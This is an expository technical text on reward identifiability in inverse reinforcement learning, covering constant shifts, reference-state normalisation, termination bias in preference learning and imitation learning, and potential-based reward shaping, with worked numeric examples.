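A reward function that gives every state the same number is still constant after any scaling and shifting. All constant functions therefore form one class, which contains no other functions. Amin and Singh use the zero function to represent it. Under a constant function every policy is optimal in every environment, whereas under θ an agent that can always choose between B and C has only one optimal policy, to keep choosing B.

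Without task rewards, though, an observer who sees one policy per environment cannot detect this difference from any series of environments. If the reward is zero, Ng and Russell's condition becomes 0 ≥ 0, which holds whatever the person does. Each new environment only adds more inequalities of the same kind.

Amin and Singh conclude that one shouldn't require an IRL method to recognise indifference. An indifferent person may happen to do exactly what a person with reward θ would do. A method guaranteed to return "constant" for the indifferent person would then be wrong about the person with θ, since the evidence is the same in both cases. Under their revised definition, a method succeeds if it finds the right class whenever the true reward isn't constant. If the true reward is constant, the method may return anything. They add that in practice one usually studies agents believed to have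 some preferences. This seems a fair defence, though that belief has to come from outside the data.

The zero function also causes trouble in computation. Ng and Russell suggested choosing, from the rewards that fit the behaviour, one that makes the observed actions better than the alternatives by a wide margin. To favour simple answers, their method subtracts a penalty from this margin, equal to λ times the total size of the rewards. Doubling all the rewards doubles both the margin and the penalty. The best answer is therefore either as large as the limits on the rewards allow or exactly zero, and can jump from one to the other as λ grows. In Amin and Singh's maze experiments, the method began to return zero once λ was around 1, so they set λ to 0.5.

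## How does fixing one state's reward at zero pick a unique representative?

When tasks have known rewards of their own, two intrinsic reward functions are equivalent exactly when they differ by a constant. The class of θ = (0.5, 0.7, −0.3) therefore contains θ + 1, θ − 20 and infinitely many others. To store, compare or estimate rewards, we have to choose one of them. Amin and colleagues do this by choosing a reference state s_ref in advance and setting its reward to zero. Similarly, the differences in height between hills don't depend on where zero is, but a mapmaker has to choose a zero before labelling each hill with its height.

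The rule subtracts the reward of the reference state from the reward of every state:

C(θ) = θ − θ(s_ref) · **1**

With A as the reference state, θ becomes (0, 0.2, −0.8).

### Why there is exactly one

C(θ) is in the same class as θ, because the rule subtracts the same number from every state.

Equivalent functions have the same image under C. If θ′ is equivalent to θ, then θ′ = θ + c for some constant c. The reference state's reward is also higher by c, so the rule subtracts c more from θ′ than from θ:

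C(θ′) = θ + c · **1** − (θ(s_ref) + c) · **1** = C(θ)

Conversely, if C(θ) = C(θ′), then θ − θ′ = (θ(s_ref) − θ′(s_ref)) · **1**, so the two reward functions differ by a constant and are equivalent.

Applying the rule a second time changes nothing, because C(θ) is already zero at the reference state and the rule subtracts zero. Each class therefore contains exactly one function whose reward at s_ref is zero. For example, (1.5, 1.7, 0.7) also becomes (0, 0.2, −0.8). The function (0.5, 0.8, −0.3) is in a different class and becomes (0, 0.3, −0.8).

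The proof relies on the harder half of the earlier theorem, that reward functions with the same optimal behaviour in every environment differ only by a constant. If they could also differ in some other way, a class could contain two different functions that are both zero at s_ref, and the rule would no longer pick a unique representative.

### Parallel lines and a plane

With three states, a reward function is a point in three-dimensional space. Adding c to every reward moves the point in the direction (1, 1, 1), so each class is a straight line, and all the lines are parallel. The reward functions with θ(A) = 0 form a plane. Along each line, the reward of A rises steadily with c, so the line crosses this plane at exactly one point, which is the canonical representative of its class.

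Some planes don't pick a unique representative from each line. For example, the condition θ(A) = θ(B) describes a plane, but adding a constant to every state's reward never changes whether the condition holds. Each line therefore either lies entirely in the plane or never meets it.

Statisticians have the same problem with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each object a score and makes the probability that one beats another depend only on the difference between their scores. Wu, Junker and Niezink (2022), in *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models*, consider rules that require a weighted sum of the scores to be zero. Such a rule picks out a single set of scores as long as the weights don't add up to zero. Subtracting the weighted average from every score enforces the rule. The reference rule works because it puts all the weight on one state, while the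 condition θ(A) = θ(B) fails because its weights, 1 and −1, add up to zero.

The parallel lines also form a space, called a quotient space. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Non-Asymptotic Theory of Seminorm Lyapunov Stability* that one can add two classes by adding any member of one to any member of the other, because the sum is in the same class whichever members are chosen. The quotient space has one dimension fewer than the space of reward functions, so with A as the reference state, the two numbers 0.2 and −0.8 are enough to identify the class of θ.

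### One unknown fewer

Amin and colleagues use the missing dimension to simplify the learner's problem. They translate the MDP into a linear bandit, in which a learner picks from a finite list of options and each option's value is the dot product of its known features with a reward vector. Each policy becomes an option whose features are the policy's occupancy vector.

The direct translation has |S| unknowns, one for each state. A shorter version removes the reference state's entry from θ and from every occupancy vector. Because R(s_ref) may not be zero, this version also subtracts R(s_ref) from every entry of the task reward R before removing R's reference entry.

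This preserves the difference in value between any two policies. The shares of time sum to 1, so the share of the reference state is 1 minus all the others. Substituting this into the value of a policy, with θ(s_ref) = 0, gives

(θ + R) · η = R(s_ref) + Σ [ θ(s) + R(s) − R(s_ref) ] η(s), summed over all states except s_ref.

The sum is the policy's value in the shorter problem, and R(s_ref) is the same for every policy. The gap in value between any policy and the best one is therefore the same in both versions.

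Suppose a task in the three-state environment adds 0.1 to the reward of A and 0.4 to that of B:

| | All states (A, B, C) | Without A (B, C) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Canonical θ | (0, 0.2, −0.8) | (0.2, −0.8) |
| Task reward | (0.1, 0.4, 0) | (0.3, −0.1) |
| Value of staying in A | 0.1 | 0 |
| Value of leaving A | 0.9/7 ≈ 0.129 | 0.2/7 ≈ 0.029 |
| Advantage of leaving | 0.029 | 0.029 |

Amin and colleagues also show how to convert the shorter problem back to an MDP. Any non-negative features that add up to at most 1 are the occupancy of some policy in an MDP with one extra state. The agent starts in that extra state, which serves as the reference, and all other states are absorbing. For example, with γ = 0.5, shares of 4/7 for B and 2/7 for C result from an action in A that leads back to A with probability 1/4, to B with probability 1/2 and to C with probability 1/4. An agent that keeps taking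 this action spends the remaining 1/7 of its discounted time in A, just like an agent that goes round the original loop. They need this construction to extend their lower bound on the learner's mistakes from bandits to MDPs.

The shortcut requires a separate reward for each state. Many IRL methods instead describe states by a few features and treat the reward as a weighted sum of them. Setting one weight to zero can then change behaviour. If one feature is the distance to the nearest pedestrian, a car that gives it zero weight would ignore pedestrians. Changing the weights can add a constant to every state's reward only if some weighted sum of the features has the same non-zero value in every state. The simplest case is a feature that equals 1 everywhere, whose weight can be set to zero without changing behaviour.

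### Other ways to choose a representative

Other rules can be used instead of the reference rule. The table shows the results of applying several rules to θ and to 2θ + 1 = (2, 2.4, 0.4), which differs from θ in both scale and constant.

| Rule | Result for θ | Result for 2θ + 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reference state A | (0, 0.2, −0.8) | (0, 0.4, −1.6) |
| Reference state C | (0.8, 1, 0) | (1.6, 2, 0) |
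| Mean zero | (0.2, 0.4, −0.6) | (0.4, 0.8, −1.2) |
| Min–max | (0.8, 1, 0) | (0.8, 1, 0) |

The mean-zero rule subtracts the average reward, which is 0.3 for θ. This gives the shortest vector in the class, because the sum of squares Σ (θ(s) − c)² is smallest when c is the mean. Its length is about 0.75, compared with 0.82 for the representative with reference A and 0.91 for θ itself. Geometrically, the plane of mean-zero functions is perpendicular to the lines, while the plane θ(A) = 0 cuts them at a slant. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define the size of a class as the length of its shortest member. The same perpendicular projection gives a unique shortest member when rewards in a class can differ by more than a constant, as *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse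 Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves for rewards attached to transitions.

Amin and Singh use the min–max rule from their proof, which subtracts the lowest reward from every reward and then divides so that the highest becomes 1. On θ, it gives the same result as fixing C's reward at zero only because C has the lowest reward and the rewards happen to span exactly 1.

Dividing removes the scale, which suits Amin and Singh's setting. With task rewards, dividing would be a mistake, because θ and 2θ + 1 would get the same representative even though they are not equivalent.

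The division also magnifies small preferences. The functions (0, 0.001, 0) and (0.001, 0, 0) are almost the same, but their min–max forms are (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0). Amin and Singh measure the error of an estimate by the largest difference between the two canonical forms, which here is 1, the maximum. This measure is defensible when there are no task rewards, because these tiny preferences are then all that guides the person.

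The reference and mean-zero rules also make it easier to average several estimates. Both are linear, so the average of canonical estimates is canonical too. The average of the two min–max forms above, however, is (0.5, 0.5, 0), which isn't a min–max form because its highest reward is not 1.

### Does it matter which state is the reference?

The choice of reference state doesn't affect optimal behaviour. With A, B or C as the reference, θ becomes (0, 0.2, −0.8), (−0.2, 0, −1) or (0.8, 1, 0). The differences between states are the same in all three vectors, so in every task, all three give the same optimal policies. But the reward of A is zero in the first vector, negative in the second and positive in the third. Its sign shows only how A compares with the reference state, not whether the person likes being in A.

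The choice of reference state can also affect how large the rewards get. Amin and colleagues assume that the person's rewards lie between −1 and 1, and they keep the same limits after setting the reference reward to zero. The function (−1, 1, 0) satisfies these limits, but with A as the reference it becomes (0, 2, 1), which exceeds the upper one. Keeping the limits therefore requires the further assumption that every state's reward is within 1 of the reference state's.

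This is easy to repair in either of two ways. One is to allow canonical rewards between −2 and 2. An observer who finds each reward by repeatedly halving the range of possible values then needs only one extra step for each reward. The other is to subtract the midpoint between the highest and lowest rewards instead of the reference reward. The original rewards span at most 2, so the shifted ones stay between −1 and 1. Halving the person's rewards would work only if one also halved the task rewards, because the task rewards set the unit.

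A more practical concern is estimation error. Suppose an observer estimates θ as (0.6, 0.7, −0.3), which is wrong only in A, by 0.1. The errors after applying each rule are as follows:

| Rule | Error in A | Error in B | Error in C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference state A | 0 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Reference state C | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean zero | 0.067 | −0.033 | −0.033 |

Using A as the reference makes A's reward look perfectly known, but A's error then combines with the error in every other state. If the errors in all states are independent and have the same variance, the total variance is twice that under the mean-zero rule.

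Wu and colleagues found an example of this in a March 2020 survey that asked members of Carnegie Mellon University's statistics department which online activities they preferred. In the survey, 52 people made 750 comparisons between pairs drawn from 21 activities. The software used "Virtual Meeting" as the reference because it came first in the data, though only 8 of the comparisons involved it. As a result, all the other activities had very wide confidence intervals. When Wu and colleagues required the scores to sum to zero instead, the interval for "Virtual Meeting" was wide and most of the others were fairly narrow. They also prove that the sum-to-zero rule gives the smallest total variance in large samples, and they recommend it.

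The data contain the same information under either rule. With "Virtual Meeting" as the reference, the interval for another activity describes how much better or worse it is than virtual meetings, which 8 comparisons are too few to determine. The difference between two other activities has the same estimate and uncertainty under either rule, but a reader who looks only at the separate intervals would miss this. If one uses a reference state for rewards, it therefore makes sense to choose one whose reward the observer can estimate well.

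### How far apart are two classes?

An observer who estimates a reward function needs a measure of error that ignores added constants. One natural choice is to shift one function by the constant that brings it closest to the other, then take the largest remaining difference in any state.

Let d = θ − θ′, and let M and m be its highest and lowest values. After we subtract a constant c from d, the largest remaining difference is at least M − c and at least c − m. These add up to M − m, so at least one of them is (M − m)/2 or more. Choosing c = (M + m)/2 makes both equal to (M − m)/2, which makes the largest difference as small as possible. The distance between the classes is therefore (M − m)/2, or half the range of d.

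Chen and colleagues give the same formula and call the range the span seminorm. It behaves like a length, except that it is zero for every constant vector, not just the zero vector. Among classes, where all constant vectors count as one point, it is an ordinary length.

The reference rule can make two classes look further apart than this, because it matches the two functions at the reference state instead of using the best constant. The largest difference between C(θ) and C(θ′) is the larger of M − d(s_ref) and d(s_ref) − m. It lies between (M − m)/2 and M − m, and equals M − m when d is highest or lowest at the reference state.

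For example, let θ′ = (0.5, 0.6, −0.1). Then d = (0, 0.1, −0.2), which has a range of 0.3.

| How one aligns θ and θ′ | Differences that remain (A, B, C) | Largest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best constant | (0.05, 0.15, −0.15) | 0.15 |
| Mean zero | (0.033, 0.133, −0.167) | 0.167 |
| Reference state A | (0, 0.1, −0.2) | 0.2 |
| Reference state B | (−0.1, 0, −0.3) | 0.3 |
| Reference state C | (0.2, 0.3, 0) | 0.3 |

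The reference rule overstates the distance by at most a factor of two, which rarely matters in theory. But two researchers who used different reference states could report errors of 0.2 and 0.3 for the same estimate. Reporting the range would avoid this. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour avoid it by measuring the Euclidean length of the difference after subtracting its mean. That length is about 0.22 here.

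### What an error in the estimate costs

The range also limits how much an agent can lose by planning with an estimate. Suppose the agent believes the person's reward is θ̂, while it is really θ. In some task with task reward R, the agent follows a policy with occupancy η̂ that is optimal for θ̂ + R. The person's own optimal policy has occupancy η*. By the person's standards, the agent loses

loss = (θ + R) · (η* − η̂).

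The agent's policy is at least as good as the person's according to the estimate, so (θ̂ + R) · (η* − η̂) is zero or negative. Subtracting it can only raise the right-hand side. With e = θ − θ̂ for the error, this gives

loss ≤ e · η* − e · η̂.

The task reward has cancelled. Both terms on the right are weighted averages of the errors in individual states, since the shares in an occupancy vector are non-negative and sum to 1. Each average lies between the lowest and highest errors, so the loss is at most the range of e. Adding a constant to the estimate changes every error by the same amount, so the bound stays the same.

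Amin and colleagues use a similar step in one of their proofs, but their limit on the loss is twice the largest absolute error. This is never smaller than the range of the errors and can be much larger. If the estimate is θ + 5, the limit is 10, although the estimate is in the right class and the agent loses nothing. Shifting the estimate by the constant that minimises the largest error reduces that error to half the range, and the two limits then agree.

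These limits apply to normalised values. For ordinary discounted totals, one has to divide them by 1 − γ, so with γ = 0.99 an error with a range of 0.3 could reduce the total by up to 30.

No smaller multiple of the range would bound the loss on every task. With θ̂ = (0.5, 0.6, −0.1), the errors have a range of 0.3. Suppose an agent must choose between moving to B for good and moving to C for good. If the task reward on C is 0.71, the estimate values C at 0.61 and B at 0.6, so the agent moves to C. To the person, C is worth only 0.41 and B is worth 0.7, so the agent loses 0.29. As the task reward approaches 0.7 from above, the loss approaches 0.3.

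The loss in a particular environment is often smaller, because the two policies may spend much of their time in the same way. If their occupancy vectors overlap by 90%, the loss is at most a tenth of the range. Errors can also cancel, as they do for this estimate in the original three-state environment, where the agent loses nothing under any task reward.

A small loss can still be the largest one possible. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that a reward function and its negative rank all policies in opposite orders, however small the rewards are. Suppose the person's reward is 0.01θ and the estimate is −0.01θ. In a choice between B and C with no task reward, the agent goes to C and loses 0.01, which is the entire difference between the best and worst options. Whether the estimate is good depends on the tasks ahead, because a loss of 0.01 hardly matters when task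 rewards are around 1, but without task rewards the agent does the opposite of what the person wanted.

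## When does adding a constant change the optimal policy?

When a task can end early, adding the same constant to each step's reward can change the optimal policy. This is consistent with the theorem, which is about MDPs that run forever. A program that stops counting reward when the task ends adds the constant only to the steps before the end.

Suppose an agent is in a room with a door, and γ = 0.9. Each step in the room gives a reward of −1, and going through the door gives a reward of 0 and ends the task. The discounted return (without the factor 1 − γ) is −1/(1 − 0.9) = −10 for staying forever and 0 for leaving, so the agent should leave.

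If we now add 2 to the reward of every step, each step in the room gives a reward of 1, and staying is worth 10. Leaving is still worth 0 because there are no later steps to add 2 to, so the agent should now stay forever.

### The end is a state too

To apply the theorem, we have to describe the end as an absorbing state. The agent enters it on leaving the room and receives 0 at every step from then on, so the totals don't change. The environment now has two states, the room and the end, with rewards (−1, 0).

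Adding 2 to each step before the end gives (1, 0), so the added reward was (2, 0). In a building with many rooms it would be (2, 2, …, 2, 0). That isn't a constant shift, because the last entry differs from the others. A constant shift would add 2 to the end as well:

| | Reward in the room | Reward after the end | Staying forever | Leaving at once |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original rewards | −1 | 0 | −10 | 0 |
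| 2 added before the end only | 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 added everywhere | 1 | 2 | 10 | 20 |

In the last row, leaving is again better by 10, as it was originally.

We can also write (2, …, 2, 0) as a constant shift of 2 plus a change of −2 at the end alone. The constant shift does not affect behaviour, so adding 2 before the end has the same effect as subtracting 2 for every step after the agent has finished. These penalties total 20, which is more than the 10 by which leaving used to be better.

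Giving the end a reward of zero applies the reference rule from the previous section, with the end as the reference state. This is a natural choice because it happens automatically when a program stops adding up rewards at the end. But once the end is fixed at zero, adding a constant such as 2 to the reward of every other state produces a reward function in a different class. A positive reward now means that being in that state is better than being finished.

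This makes it risky to pick another reference state in a task that can end. Take the three-state environment with θ = (0.5, 0.7, −0.3), and let the agent also end the task from A, for a reward of 0 per step from then on. It should stay in A, where it gets 0.5 per step. With B as the reference state, the rewards become (−0.2, 0, −1), and the reward after the task ends becomes −0.7 per step. Staying in A is still better than ending. But if the program stops adding up rewards when the task ends, it replaces the −0.7 with 0, and the agent should end the task at once because 0 is better than −0.2.

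There are two safe ways to handle an end state whose reward isn't zero. The first is to subtract that reward from every state's reward, which turns (1, 2) back into (−1, 0). The second is to give the agent a single reward when the episode ends, equal to the discounted sum of the rewards it would have received afterwards. For (1, 2) with γ = 0.9, that reward is 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20.

### How long each policy lasts

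When an episode stops without entering an end state that keeps receiving c, adding c to each step raises a policy's value by c times its expected discounted length, which counts the steps before the end with weights 1, γ, γ² and so on. If the better of two policies has a value G higher and the other has an expected discounted length D longer, their order reverses once c exceeds G/D. In the room, G and D are both 10, so adding 0.5 doesn't change the optimal policy, but adding more than 1 makes the agent stay.

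*RL Solutions Chap3*, a reader's answers to textbook exercises, works through the undiscounted case. A positive constant adds to the return at every step, so the agent prefers longer episodes. It would rather stay in a maze than escape, and would rather win a game of noughts and crosses late than early.

A large enough constant would even make the agent prefer a long draw to a quick win. In noughts and crosses, the first player makes at most five moves and can win on the third. Suppose a win gives a reward of 1 and a draw gives 0, and we add 0.6 per move. A win on the third move is then worth 1 + 3 × 0.6 = 2.8, and a draw that fills the board is worth 5 × 0.6 = 3. A negative constant makes the agent prefer shorter games.

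If episodes last equally long under every policy, as with a fixed horizon, D is zero and no constant can reverse the order. The same is true if episodes end at random moments the agent can't influence, such as with a 10% chance after each step. The theorem therefore requires either that the end count as a state and receive the constant like any other, or that all policies from a given state have the same expected discounted length.

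Without discounting, staying in the end state forever would again make the total rewards infinite. One can instead add steps at the end state until all episodes have the same length.

### Comparisons that leave the constant open

The constant causes practical trouble when researchers learn a reward function from people's preferences. They commonly show people two short pieces of behaviour, called segments, and ask which they prefer. They usually assume that people tend to choose the segment with the higher total reward, or partial return. If both segments have three steps, adding c to every reward adds 3c to both totals, so researchers cannot determine c from such comparisons, however many they collect.

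Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) point out in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that adding a constant to the learned reward can change an agent's behaviour in a task that can end early. In their example, an agent on a grid gets a reward of −1 for each step towards a goal. A learned reward that is higher by 2 throughout fits the comparisons equally well, but each step then gives +1 and the agent avoids the goal.

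They solve this by including segments in which the task ends before the last step. The remaining steps take place in the absorbing state, whose reward they set to 0. Suppose one segment reaches the goal on its first step and spends two steps in the absorbing state, while the other takes three steps without reaching the goal. If each step outside the absorbing state has a reward of −1, the totals are −1 and −3, and the usual formula predicts that people choose the first segment 88% of the time. If that reward is 1, the totals are 1 and 3, and the prediction falls to 12%. The comparison now depends on the constant because the segments contain different numbers of these steps. Skalse and colleagues' judge revealed the constant for the same reason, by comparing pieces of different lengths.

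Knox and colleagues tested this with people recruited online. The task was to drive a delivery van around a 10 × 10 grid. The reward was +$50 for reaching the destination, −$50 for hitting a sheep, and −$1 for each step on ordinary road. The participants were taught these amounts, so the researchers knew the correct reward function and could score what each method learned. They excluded 58 of the 143 participants for poor answers about the rules and 35 for preferring a collision with a sheep at least once. The other 50 supplied 1,812 preferences between three-step segments.

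With all the data, the partial-return method learned a reward function that led to nearly optimal driving. Without the pairs that contained early endings, its score was −12.7, on a scale where random driving scores 0 and the best policy scores 1. The score was probably so far below random because the van kept driving around without ever finishing, as one would expect if the learned constant was too high.

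A second method still scored 0.999 without the early endings. It assumes that people judge segments by regret, which is how far the actions fall short of the best available ones. Regret depends on the constant even when segments are equally long. A step towards the goal has no regret if each step gives a reward of −1, but it does if each step gives +1, because the agent should then avoid the goal.

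The −12.7 comes from one task and one set of preferences. The researchers had collected the early endings to help the partial-return method, after it had failed on their first batch of data. But in simulations on 100 randomly generated grids, where each method learned from preferences that fitted its own assumptions, leaving out early endings again hurt only the partial-return method.

### Is time after the end worth nothing?

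Knox and colleagues call their remedy imperfect. It adds an assumption about the task that the preferences don't contain, and they doubt that people always treat the time after a task ends as worth zero. For example, finishing a delivery might free the van for another job.

This doubt matters less if people value every step after the end equally and take those steps into account. Suppose a step of the current job is worth 1 and a step of free time is worth 2. If the reward for each step after the end is fixed at 0, the learned reward for a working step is −1. The functions (1, 2) and (−1, 0) are in the same class, so the van correctly finishes the job.

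If people judge only the part of the segment that they can see moving, they count free time as 0 in their comparisons, although they value it at 2. The learned rewards are then (1, 0), and the van never finishes. The outcome depends on how people understand the question, which a researcher might be able to influence through the instructions.

Other ways of choosing the constant also involve assumptions. According to Knox and colleagues, earlier work normalised the learned rewards or penalised large ones without discussing what this implied about the person's goals. Subtracting the mean doesn't change the optimal policy in a task that never ends. But if three states have rewards (−1, −1, −4) and the end state has 0, subtracting the mean from those three rewards alone gives (1, 1, −2). An agent that should leave as soon as possible would now stay in the first state if it could. Forcing every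 episode to last equally long avoids the problem during training but changes the task, and Knox and colleagues ask researchers who do this to explain what bias it introduces.

### Small errors and endless loops

Even when the reward after termination is fixed at 0, errors in the learned rewards can change whether the optimal policy ends the episode or continues. A follow-up paper, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023), examines a learner that assumes preferences come from partial return when they really come from regret. The learner then estimates each action's advantage and treats that estimate as a reward.

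If the advantage estimates were exact, an agent couldn't gain by going round in a loop, because the best action in each state has an advantage of 0 and all others have negative advantages. But comparisons between equally long segments leave an additive constant undetermined here too. If all the estimates are slightly too high, a loop can have a positive total reward, which the agent can collect repeatedly.

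Knox and colleagues tried the same remedy on 30 random grids with simulated preferences, adding endless steps in the absorbing state with reward 0. This moved the highest estimate in each state closer to 0, especially with more data, but didn't bring it all the way there. They report that agents which used the estimates as rewards performed poorly without the added steps. An agent that simply picked the action with the highest estimate in each state didn't noticeably benefit. (The captions of their plots name this second agent as the one that improved, which looks like a slip, since a common constant can't change which action has the highest estimate.)

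A further 1,080 runs on 90 small grids compared the two kinds of agent. An agent that treats the estimates as rewards should never finish if the loop with the highest total estimated reward has a positive total, and should always finish if that total is negative. Whether this helps or hurts depends on whether finishing is really best. The two agents performed differently in 75 runs, and the prediction about which would do better was right in 73 of them. In the other two, both were close to optimal.

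The experiments used γ = 0.999, so an error of 0.01 per step adds up to a discounted total of 10 if the agent collects it forever. So it makes sense that the paper still warns of an arbitrary bias towards seeking or avoiding the end of the episode, even with the absorbing steps added.

The same paper discusses fine-tuning language models on human preferences. The methods it covers treat each reply as a separate task with a single decision. Every policy then receives one reward per task, so adding a constant doesn't change which policy is optimal. The constant could matter if developers used the learned reward over whole conversations, because a model might be able to prolong them or cut them short.

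### When a reward formula sets the constant

In imitation learning, the choice of reward formula can fix the constant before any data are collected. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) describe this problem in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, a paper on adversarial imitation learning, where a classifier learns to distinguish an expert's steps from the agent's. The agent's reward for a step increases with D, the classifier's estimate of the probability that the step came from the expert. One common reward is −log(1 − D), which is never negative, and another is log D, which is never positive.

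Neither formula would cause a bias if the task never ended, but these methods assign the end a reward of zero, usually implicitly. Using zero is only a convention as long as the other rewards can be either positive or negative. If they are all positive, the agent gains reward by continuing, so it delays the end regardless of what the expert did. If they are all negative, the agent tries to finish early, even if the expert kept going for as long as possible.

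In a small example from the paper, an agent can earn more than the expert it is supposed to copy. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. The agent goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and then to the goal. Steps from 1 to 2 make up half of the expert's steps and half of the agent's, so the best possible classifier gives them D = 1/2. Steps to the goal make up half of the expert's steps and a quarter of the agent's, so they get D = 2/3. The expert never goes from 2 to 1, so that step gets D = 0.

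With −log(1 − D) and natural logarithms, the three rewards are about 0.69, 1.10 and 0. (Kostrikov and colleagues use base-10 logarithms, which changes only the scale.) At γ = 0.99, the expert's route has a discounted return of 1.78 and the detour has 2.44, because the agent collects the 0.69 twice on the detour. The expert's route is better only if γ is below about 0.73.

Now suppose the end also gets D = 1/2, which gives it a reward of 0.69 per step, and the other rewards stay the same. The expert reaches the end two steps earlier and collects two more of these rewards, worth about 1.35 after discounting. This is more than the detour's advantage of 0.66, so the direct route is better again.

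Kostrikov and colleagues also tested a reward that was only a constant. They used an untrained classifier that gave D = 1/2 for every step of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop forward without falling. The robot could keep collecting this reward only by not falling, and it reached about a third of the expert's score without seeing any demonstration. It did better than behavioural cloning, which trains an agent to copy the expert's actions directly. A good score in such a task is therefore weak evidence that a method has learned what the expert wants.

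In the paper, the researchers include the absorbing state in the classifier's input and learn a reward for it. They add a marker to each state's description, which is 1 for the absorbing state and 0 otherwise. If the expert finishes quickly and the agent doesn't, the expert's data contain more time in the absorbing state, so the classifier can reward finishing. They also tried giving the reward for all the time after the end as a single sum. This is mathematically equivalent, but it was much less stable in practice.

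They tested the method on two tasks in which a simulated robot arm had to reach a block or push one block next to another as quickly as possible. People had demonstrated the tasks in virtual reality. With the always-positive reward and no learned reward for the end of an episode, the agent failed completely despite 600 demonstrations, whereas the new method learned quickly. The learned end reward may not explain all of the improvement, because the published pseudocode for the new method also uses a different reward, log D − log(1 − D), which can be positive or negative.

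That formula doesn't remove the need to treat the end as a state. Early in training, the classifier easily recognises the agent's clumsy steps, so most rewards are negative and the agent learns to end episodes early. Learning a reward for the end corrects this too, but it is somewhat inconvenient. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) notes that it turns a finite task into an infinite one, and that programmers have to add the extra state to environments built without it.

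## What if rewards depend on actions and next states?

A reward can depend on how the agent reaches a state as well as on the state itself. For example, a traveller can reach the same city by train or by plane, and one journey may cost more. Let R(s, a, s′) be the agent's whole reward, including any task reward, for taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′. If the reward depends only on the state, R(s, a, s′) equals θ(s′) when the agent collects it on arrival and θ(s) when the agent collects it on departure.

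Many more changes to the reward then leave behaviour alone. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state, its potential, and add to the reward of every transition

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

This is potential shaping. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that it preserves the optimal policies for any transition probabilities and original reward, and that no other addition does so in every case. So if task rewards can depend on transitions too, two reward functions are behaviourally equivalent in all tasks exactly when they differ by potential shaping.

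The theorem addresses a practical problem. An agent may take a very long time to reach a distant goal by chance, so engineers often add small rewards along the way. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on the 1999 paper, Klassen (2016) describes an experiment in which a simulated cyclist got a reward for riding towards a goal but no penalty for riding away from it. The cyclist rode in circles around the starting point.

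In Klassen's simplified version, each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and there is no discounting. With a bonus of 3 for each step in the right direction, a step forward gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so the cyclist gains 1 from each round trip and can repeat it forever. Potential shaping removes this gain. If the potential rises by 3 with each step towards the goal, shaping adds 3 for a step forward and subtracts 3 for a step back, so the two cancel.

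### Why the additions cancel

Suppose the agent visits the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The additions have a discounted total of

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels, as does every later term except the last. After n steps, only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) remains. If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to zero as n grows, which leaves −Φ(s₀). The agent can't influence where it starts, so it has no reason to change its behaviour.

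The sum is the same along every possible route, even when transitions are random, so the value of every policy from state s falls by exactly Φ(s). (Values here are discounted totals, without the factor 1 − γ.) Klassen points out that shaping therefore preserves near-optimal policies as well as optimal ones.

In the three-state environment with γ = 0.5, let B have a potential of 1 and the other states 0. Moving from A to B then adds 0.5 to the reward, and moving from B to C subtracts 1. The penalty comes one step later, so it is discounted by half and cancels the bonus. Staying in A is still worth 1 and always leaving about 0.771. If a designer added only the bonus of 0.5, always leaving would be worth about 1.343, and the agent would keep going in circles like the cyclist.

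Without discounting, shaping rewards add up to zero around any loop. People sometimes explain the theorem this way, as Parr (2024) does for the undiscounted case in *Shaping*. With discounting, the sum is generally not zero, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses. In the example, going round the loop once from B adds −1 + 0.25 × 0.5 = −0.875. But an agent that starts in B loses a total of 1 over its whole future whether or not it keeps going round.

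The potentials have to be bounded, which they always are when there are finitely many states. To see why, suppose an agent starts at position 0 on an infinite line and chooses between walking right forever and walking left forever. Let γ = 0.5, and let the potential Φ be 2ⁿ at each position n ≥ 0 and 0 at every negative position. Every step to the right then adds 0.5 × 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 2ⁿ = 0 to the reward, while the first step to the left adds −1 and later steps add nothing. This makes walking left worse by 1 relative to walking right, because the term γⁿΦ(sₙ) stays at 1 on the way right instead of shrinking to 0.

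### Why no other addition is safe

The other half of the theorem, as *Robusta* (2021) restates it, is that if F is not potential shaping, there are transition probabilities and a reward for which no policy that is optimal after adding F was optimal before.

To prove this, it is enough to find two ways of behaving from the same state for which F has different totals. We can then choose the reward R = −F/2. Before the addition the agent maximises −F/2, and afterwards it maximises F/2, so its preference between the two reverses. (The midpoint between two reward functions removed ties in the same way for state rewards.)

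Suppose first that F depends on the action, so that it gives different amounts for two actions that take the agent from s to s′. In an environment where the agent can take either action and then stays in s′, the two actions give different totals.

If F doesn't depend on the action, we can write it as F(s, s′). Pick any state z, and let −Φ(s) be the total that F gives an agent which goes from s straight to z and stays there:

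−Φ(s) = F(s, z) + γF(z, z)/(1 − γ).

An agent can go from x to z directly or through y. The direct route has a total of −Φ(x), and the detour has a total of F(x, y) − γΦ(y). If these were equal for every x and y, then F(x, y) would always equal γΦ(y) − Φ(x), and F would be potential shaping. We assumed it isn't, so the totals differ for some x and y. We build an environment in which the agent chooses between those two routes. If two of the three states coincide, a loop replaces one of the routes and the argument still works.

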